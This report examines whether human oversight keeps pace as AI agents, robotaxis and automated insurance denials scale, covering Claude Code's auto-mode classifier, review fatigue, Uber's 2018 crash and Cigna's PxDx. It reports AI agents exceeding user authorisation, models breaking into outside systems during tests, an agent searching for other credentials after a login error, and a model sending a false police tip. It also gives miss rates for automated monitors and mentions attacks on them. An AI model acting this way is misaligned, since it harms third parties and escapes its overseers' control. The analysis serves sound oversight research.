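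An independent survey supports this interpretation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. People may be better at supervising an agent's goals than its individual commands.

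Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules cover any program written in a particular language, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

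Wu and colleagues also asked developers about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed agents' code were not noticeably more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance. An action can do damage that never appears in the finished code, so someone who reads every line may still miss it.

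Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

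These answers describe developers' habits and don't show whether they made mistakes. Developers may misremember what they did, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished too quickly. Still, the survey results are consistent with Anthropic's usage data.

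If people have limited attention, they could catch more harmful actions when asked to review fewer actions overall. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Suppose five of 500 actions are harmful. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches harmful ones at the testers' rate of 13.6% will stop about 0.7 on average. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only five actions, three of them harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones, the reviewer will stop 2.7 on average, even though the filter lets the other two harmful actions through.

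### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used an AI model to grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

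This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned users to one mode or the other. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is riskier.

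The percentages also depend on which sessions got flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer, but cannot establish that claim.

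### Removing the requests by default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on, although Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps for the same three plans. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code returns to it if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

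Anthropic also claims a commercial gain, reporting that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The company doesn't say how it made this comparison. If the most productive developers were the first to adopt auto mode, they would have submitted more anyway. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

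One can see the change as replacing a safeguard that had already failed, since most users were not examining each command and many had turned approval requests off. An automated check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is a large improvement on that, even if it makes mistakes.

One can also see auto mode as a withdrawal of human review, and Anthropic's own statements partly support this view. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. It also warned that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

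The testers may have failed partly because of how the software asked for their approval. Anthropic compared its automated check with people facing a stream of mostly routine requests, not with people who received only a few requests that clearly explained the consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents and found that current systems often make users choose between repeatedly approving actions and relying on an automated review they cannot inspect.

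A single automated check also misses the same dangerous commands for every user, so an attacker who finds one could use it against many people. Human reviewers vary more, but that gives little protection when 86% of them approve the command.

For ordinary coding, the first view fits the evidence better. The second view is right about careful reviewers and people who work on live systems, for whom the new default could remove a check that worked. They can restore that check, but only if they realise the change matters to them.

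### Reviewing the finished code

Even when nobody approves an agent's individual actions, a colleague may still review the final pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this kind of review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from between January 2024 and April 2026.

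The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 changed lines to 61. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what people did:

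| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50 | About 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew far more. Most of the extra ones were approved without comment or received no human review. Reviewers may read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, so the table doesn't show how many of these approvals were rubber stamps.

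The researchers found no sudden rise in defects. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are encouraging, but the measures miss problems that nobody has noticed yet and reveal little about whether the code will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than total pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code.

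The company was also unusual in that it was keen to use AI tools and set no limit on spending for them. Results from public projects are more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people on the code-sharing site GitHub reviewed agents' pull requests less often than human ones, but that the gap was narrowing. Most projects merged few or no changes without review. Those that did merge unreviewed changes were selective, accepting 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of their bug fixes. Focusing on riskier changes is sensible when reviewers are scarce, provided that the projects judge the risk correctly.

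Fast approval is not a reliable sign of careless review either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were accepted faster on average than human ones, yet those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower in scope. At the company in the other study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

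In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### One person with several agents

Fewer interruptions also let one person run several agents at once. Vorwerck describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks them when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Anthropic chose to showcase him as a customer, so his experience may not be typical.

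Longer unattended runs can make the fan-out formula misleading. If an agent works for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives four agents per person. If the agent works nine times longer before needing that minute, the formula gives 28. But the agent may not work well for all the time it runs before stopping.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to review finished work. If each agent submits one pull request an hour, and each pull request takes 15 minutes to review, 28 agents would create seven hours of review work every hour. One person working without a break could review the output of only four agents. Removing permission requests would then move the bottleneck to the final review.

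In the survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to follow changes across files, sessions or agents. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand. The survey cannot show which caused which, but with other automation, people check less when they are busy.

### Ten weeks to find a false police tip

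A person who reviews an agent's work afterwards can undo a bad change to a program but cannot recall a message the agent has already sent. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July 2026. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them.

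Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The police had not noticed the tip because it had been marked as spam and never reached the officers who check tips.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. That seems fair for the tip itself, but only the spam label kept it from wasting detectives' time. Anthropic shut down the automated process when it found the tip, which suggests that the process had kept running for the ten weeks before then, long enough for a model that repeats a mistake to do a lot of damage.

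Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. A search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

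The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to estimate how many serious cases the search would miss.

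Few developers could carry out even a small search of this kind. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

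## Do firms cut supervision as they grow, or need less of it?

When a company adds machines faster than supervisors, it may have improved the machines so that each needs less help, or it may have accepted worse supervision. The staffing ratio looks the same either way. Anthropic defended its removal of approval prompts with evidence that an automated check worked better, while a union representing TikTok's moderators objected that the AI replacing them was immature. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires data about the work itself, which companies rarely publish.

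### What would tell them apart

Suppose a robotaxi company triples its mileage but employs only 50% more remote assistants, so each covers twice as many miles. If requests per mile have halved, the assistants are no busier than before. If requests per mile have fallen by only 20%, each assistant has 60% more to answer. An assistant who used to be busy 40% of the time would then be busy 64% of the time, which could be harmless because it is still below the 70% utilisation limit. One who used to be busy 50% of the time would be busy 80% of the time, which is above the limit.

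A company could track five measures against the number of people on duty:

| Measure | If the machines need less help | If supervision is getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile or per action | Fall at least as fast as staff per mile or action | Fall more slowly than staff, or not at all |
| Time to answer, including at the busiest hour | Steady or shorter | Longer |
| Catch rate on known faults | Steady or higher | Lower |
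| Backlog | Steady or smaller | Growing |
| Incidents per mile or per action | Steady or falling | Rising, perhaps after a delay |

Each measure can mislead on its own. A company can reduce requests by programming the machine to ask less often, without making it better at the task. Answers arrive sooner if staff stop reading the questions properly, and a backlog disappears if software closes old cases automatically. The catch rate is harder to distort if the company tests its supervisors on realistic faults and already knows the right response to each. A company that cut staff while all five measures held steady would have a convincing case for efficiency.

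Incidents matter most, but they are usually too rare to guide staffing, and a company should not wait for serious crashes to accumulate to find out whether a control room has enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in the incident rate, a company would need about 80 incidents before the staffing cut and 120 over the same mileage afterwards.

### Why a company might cut an hour that is worth paying for

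Suppose an hour of a reviewer's time costs $30 and prevents $50 of harm on average. The hour is worth paying for. But if the company bears only 40% of the harm, and customers or strangers bear the rest, the hour saves the company only $20, so the company is $10 better off without it.

The company keeps the hour only if:

share of the harm it bears × harm prevented > cost of the hour

In this example, the company's share of the harm has to exceed 60%. Liability can raise that share. If courts made the company pay for 70% of the harm, the hour of supervision would save it $35. Reputation works in a similar way, because customers may leave when they hear about failures. If cutting the hour cost the company another $12 in lost business, keeping it would be worth $32.

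A rule helps only if someone enforces it. Suppose a regulator requires the hour and fines the company $200 whenever it finds one missing. Cutting the hour saves the company $30 but exposes it to $20 of harm plus the expected fine. If the regulator finds 10% of the missing hours, the expected fine is $20, so cutting the hour costs $40 and the company keeps the reviewer. If the regulator finds only 4%, the expected fine is $8, so cutting the hour costs $28 and the company cuts it.

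The model becomes more interesting when the machines improve. Additional reviewers usually prevent less harm than the first one, as in these invented figures:

| Reviewer on duty | Harm prevented per hour | After the machines halve their faults |
|---|---|---|
| First | $120 | $60 |
| Second | $80 | $40 |
| Third | $50 | $25 |
| Fourth | $25 | $12.50 |

At $30 an hour, three reviewers are worth having before the improvement and two afterwards. A company that bears 40% of the harm employs two before and none afterwards, because even the first reviewer now saves it only $24 an hour. The improvement justified one fewer reviewer, but the company cut two. Proof that a machine has improved therefore doesn't justify a particular staffing level by itself.

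### Drifting towards an accident

Managers usually don't know how much harm an hour of review prevents, though the cost model assumes they do. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in 1997 that does not require anyone to knowingly accept harm.

Rasmussen described an organisation's everyday practice as moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third causes accidents. Managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to work, and both push practice towards the accident boundary. People notice a budget overrun or an exhausting shift straight away, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it. Each cut that causes no accident makes the next one look safe. Rasmussen thought this gradual migration explained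 disasters such as Chernobyl and the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge better than a coincidence of unrelated errors.

His account also implies a different remedy, which is to show managers how much margin they have left, for example through utilisation and catch rates. Heavier liability does little to restrain managers who sincerely believe a cut is safe.

Research on "high-reliability organisations" gives reasons to doubt that drift is inevitable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin examined American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and described organisations that kept overlapping checks despite constant pressure to get more done. The Air Force made ten pilots per patrol its minimum after years of operating with fewer, which also shows that an organisation can move back from the boundary.

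Hindsight is a more serious problem for the theory. Investigators study organisations that have had accidents, and almost any organisation will have saved money on something beforehand. They don't study companies that made the same saving without an accident. Drift can therefore be used to explain any accident afterwards, even if it doesn't help predict accidents. Measurements recorded before anyone knows the outcome would make the theory easier to test.

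### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving division grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 by March 2018, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Its test centre in Tempe, Arizona, had 40 cars and 254 operators. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two operators. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other recorded unusual events on a laptop, called out road signs and looked for abnormal driving.

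In September and October 2017, Uber combined these jobs into one. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars and that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person. Neither reason concerns how often the software made mistakes, which should determine how many people watch the road.

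Working 40 hours a week each, Uber's operators in Tempe at the time of the crash could have staffed every car with two people for about 18 hours a day, before allowing for training, breaks and leave. Uber could have kept the second operator and continued testing, though for somewhat fewer hours.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By design, it then waited a second before braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control.

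The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before impact. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Checks that follow a report find more violations than random checks would, but 18 cases should still have led Uber to search more widely. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter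 of 2017.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more work and eliminated a safeguard, which made the poor oversight more harmful.

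Investigators did not find that a second operator would have prevented the crash, but one would probably have helped. If two operators had each looked away independently for a third of the trip, nobody would have been watching for about 11% of it instead of 33%. Having a colleague in the next seat also makes an operator less likely to watch television on the job.

Uber removed or weakened several safeguards, including the second operator, each for a reason that made some sense by itself. It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's own. It delayed its own software's braking because of false alarms. These choices made the car more dependent on the operator, and then removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do.

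That sequence fits Rasmussen's account better than the cost model. Uber bore a large share of the cost. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, closed the Tempe centre and laid off the staff there. If its managers had estimated that risk accurately, self-interest alone might have led them to keep two people in each car.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

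### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Uber removed an existing safeguard, whereas Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had little review of its automated decisions from the start, even as their number grew.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software, which checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for a test or treatment. If it isn't, a company doctor signs off on the denial. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

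At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of work. At two minutes per claim, they would have taken 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about 29 doctors over the two months. One former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

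Doctors had not been reviewing these claims carefully before PxDx either. Most were for a few hundred dollars, and denying one after a proper review could cost about as much, so Cigna often paid. PxDx made denials cheap. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created it, told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each denial manually would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more doctors.

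In an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna officials estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. They acknowledged that this would create "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. In another document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

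If 10% of those 17,800 denials were wrong, patients would face about $240,000 in bills that Cigna should have paid. If 5% of those patients appealed and won, Cigna would pay only about $12,000 of that. Having doctors spend two minutes on each claim, at $150 an hour, would cost $89,000. If the doctors caught every mistake, the review would save patients far more than it cost, but Cigna would pay for both the doctors and the claims.

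Here each mistake a reviewer catches costs the insurer money, so the incentive is stronger than in the cost model, where the reviewer saved the company something. The incentive is weaker where an employer pays the claims and Cigna only administers the plan, since the employer then gets the direct saving.

Patients across the industry rarely appeal. PBS, the American public broadcaster, cited federal data showing that patients appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. An insurer therefore learns very little about its mistakes from appeals. The other denials weren't necessarily wrong, since many patients presumably had no grounds to appeal.

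Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the review happens after treatment, so it affects who pays and does not stop anyone from getting care.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, the court dismissed their claim for benefits and three of the six named plaintiffs. It let the other three proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, to act in members' interests, and had violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna (2025) then admitted using PxDx for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" but denied that it was an "algorithm".

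In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients argued that doctors had rubber-stamped denials instead of judging each case. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical evidence. It also said they would reverse a denial on appeal if given evidence that the test was necessary.

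One of the three remaining plaintiffs dropped out in August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By later that month, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties had proposed that the patients apply by 29 October to represent a larger class, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The California court had earlier scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027 and had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

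Cigna's defence has some merit, because a doctor may need only a few seconds to confirm that a policy clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis. But then the doctor adds little to the software's check, and patients who expect a medical judgment aren't getting one. The software's mistakes are also likely to involve facts that the codes leave out.

In one such case described by ProPublica, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the patient's medical record found the test necessary, and Cigna finally paid for it more than seven months after it was done.

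One case doesn't establish an error rate. Cigna could estimate the rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denied claims with the full patient records. The results would matter more than whether the average review took 1.2 seconds or ten.

### When fewer people is the right answer

Robotaxi companies have better reasons to expect each assistant to cover more cars. Waymo wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that its staffing would change as requests per mile fell. Larger fleets can also share assistants more efficiently, as long as the cars do not all need help at once. California's figures on long stops don't show whether requests have fallen.

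Understaffing also saves less than one might expect. Waymo drives about 340 miles and provides about 34 rides for each hour a remote agent is on duty. If an agent costs $30 an hour, that comes to about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. Doubling the miles per agent would save about 4 cents a mile, or roughly $9 million a year at Waymo's February 2026 mileage. Its agents in the Philippines probably cost less than $30 an hour, which would reduce the saving.

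At the same wage, a second operator in a test car that averages 15 mph costs $2 a mile, more than 20 times as much as Waymo's remote agents. The largest savings come from taking people out of the car, and a company that has done that has less to gain from cutting its remote staff. Waymo's letter describes its remote agents as a small part of a workforce that also includes mechanics, electricians and cleaners, so the company may look for labour savings mainly in other jobs.

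A robotaxi company also notices some shortages of supervisors quickly, because a car that waits too long for an answer stops earning fares. An insurer, by contrast, saves money when it doesn't review a denial. Supervision is therefore more likely to erode where the machine carries on without a supervisor than where it has to wait for one. This is a reason to be more suspicious of the layoffs of content moderators than of a rising number of cars per remote agent.

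Robotaxi companies still don't bear all the consequences of delays. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo lost fares, but blocked vehicles also hurt the city's emergency services and the people waiting for them. A wrong answer can also get a car moving sooner than a careful one, as it did beside the school bus in Austin. Companies therefore have more reason to answer quickly than to prepare for rare emergencies or check that their answers are right.

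Some organisations have added people or made it easier to do so, often after something went wrong. Uber restored the second operator after a death, and after the blackout Waymo said it had improved its ability to add staff. This fits Rasmussen's view that organisations find the accident boundary by crossing it, although unpublicised staffing increases are easy to miss. Zoox's policy of adding staff or withdrawing cars when its remote workers get too busy is more encouraging because it doesn't depend on an accident.

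### What companies know and outsiders don't

Robotaxi companies already collect much of the data needed to tell whether they need less supervision as they grow or are simply cutting it. According to their letters to Senator Markey, Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day and scores its agents on accuracy and speed. Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a car and resolve a request, and May Mobility keeps a database of remote interactions and searches it for cases that could have been handled better.

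Waymo argues that publishing its request rates would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. That is a reasonable concern about exact figures, but a company could publish only the trend. If it set requests per mile, staff per mile and error rates to 100 in a base year, outsiders could see whether staffing had fallen faster than the need for it without learning the actual numbers. The same approach would work for moderation and insurance claims.

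An outside auditor could check the underlying figures. Waymo has hired one, TÜV SÜD, which spent several days in 2025 examining training and daily operations at a remote assistance centre. As Waymo describes it, the audit tested whether the company followed the industry's recommended practice, not whether its agents had become busier or less accurate as the fleet grew.

Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's staffing ratio reflects better cars, reduced supervision or both. The Uber and Cigna cases are much better documented but still leave gaps. Investigators had access to Uber's records only because someone died, and ProPublica relied on leaked documents and former employees for its account of Cigna.

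## Can better design let one person supervise more?

Better design can let one person supervise more machines, mostly by reducing the number of decisions that person has to make. Software can screen actions, rank them by risk or group them into plans. Planted faults can test whether the supervisor is still paying attention, and a supervisor being busy is less dangerous if the machine can stop safely. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and a company can cancel out the benefit by giving each supervisor more machines.

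### Screening actions automatically

In March 2026, Anthropic explained how Claude Code's auto mode decides which actions to block. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can also edit files inside the project without one because the developer can undo those edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to an AI model that judges them in two stages.

The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. An action runs if this stage allows it; otherwise the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could hide instructions. After a block,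 the agent is told why and can look for a safer route.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage eliminates about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. A company could instead ask a person to settle every case on which the two stages disagree. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. At these rates, the second stage would clear about 8,100 harmless actions and one harmful action that the first had flagged. A person spending a minute on each would need 135 hours to look for the harmful one, so Anthropic's choice makes sense for ordinary coding.

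The sample has only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also leaves out any that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from actions that an employee had refused or that came to light afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A careful user would not make that mistake, because they know what they meant. This is why Anthropic said the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, where one wrong approval may be impossible to undo.

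Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since attacked the check with artificial examples. Anthropic responded by giving the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose files they could delete. The automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions.

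The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When the researchers added a sentence stating which environment, owner and project the agent was allowed to touch, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions. When the agents repeated 384 tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help.

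Writing one sentence per task takes much less effort than giving dozens of approvals. But Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from the answer key, and a real user may forget a rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. The check may also fail to enforce a stated rule. Codex's check sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the damage looked limited.

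### Choosing which actions people see

If people can review only a fraction of the actions, which ones they see matters a great deal. Suppose a company reviews a random 2% of the 100,000 actions in the example. At a minute each, those 2,000 reviews take 33 hours, and the sample has only an 18% chance of including any of the 10 harmful actions. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching any is under 3%.

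Now suppose software ranks the actions by risk, and the riskiest 2% include 8 of the 10 harmful ones:

| | Random 2% | Riskiest 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| Harmful actions in the sample, on average | 0.2 | 8 |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 2.7% | 69% |

Ranking lets reviewers catch 40 times as many harmful actions in the same 33 hours, but about nine of the 10 still get through. To catch more, the company also has to improve the reviewing. If reviewers caught half of the eight harmful actions they saw, they would stop four. A more precise ranking could make this easier. If those eight were among the riskiest 200 actions, reviewers could spend 10 minutes on each of the 200 in the same 33 hours.

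The 69% figure holds only if the reviewers' chances of catching each action are independent. If all eight harmful actions rely on the same trick, a reviewer who falls for one will probably fall for the rest.

Ranking also requires some agreement about what counts as risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports agreement of 0.52 among several reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A ranking that suits one team may therefore hide actions that another team would want to see.

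Reviewers will also never see the two harmful actions that the software ranked as safe. The company should keep reviewing some low-ranked actions at random, mainly to measure what the ranking misses. This requires a large sample. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, finding no harmful actions in a random sample of 3,000 would show only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are harmful, at 95% confidence.

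Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed less review was probably better at identifying which of its answers might be wrong. A company choosing between AI systems should compare how much review each one needs as well as how often it is right.

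### Approving plans instead of single steps

A coding task might involve 40 actions. A user who spends five minutes approving them has 7.5 seconds for each. The user could instead spend those five minutes reading one plan, which also shows how the steps fit together. This is hard to see from a single command.

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests they read the plans. But rejection rates vary between systems. *Waypoint* (2026) describes HULA, which asks engineers to approve a list of planned changes to each file before it writes any code. They approved 82% of its plans. Neither rate shows whether people who review plans catch more harmful actions, and *Waypoint* cautions that approving a plan does not prove someone read it carefully.

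Plans can also weaken later checks. *Waypoint* cites interviews showing that experienced developers sometimes assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they spent less effort reviewing the code.

That assumption is risky because agents run into problems that the plan does not cover. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent got a login error and started searching for other credentials it could use. A user who had approved the plan would have had no warning of this. Each action therefore has to be checked against the plan, and software can do that without interrupting the user. A plan that lists which files and systems the agent may change also supplies the kind of rule that was missing in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

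*Waypoint* recommends that plans also state the agent's assumptions, where they came from, and how the user can tell whether the task succeeded. A list of steps alone doesn't show which steps rest on a guess. After the work is done, the user can compare the plan with evidence of what the agent did.

That evidence has to be easy to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned record of an agent's actions. But speed helps only if people look for the right thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

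### Planting known faults

A company normally can't tell how many faults its supervisors miss, because nobody notices the missed ones. It can find out by planting some faults itself. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was planted, and the system records every planted item the screener misses.

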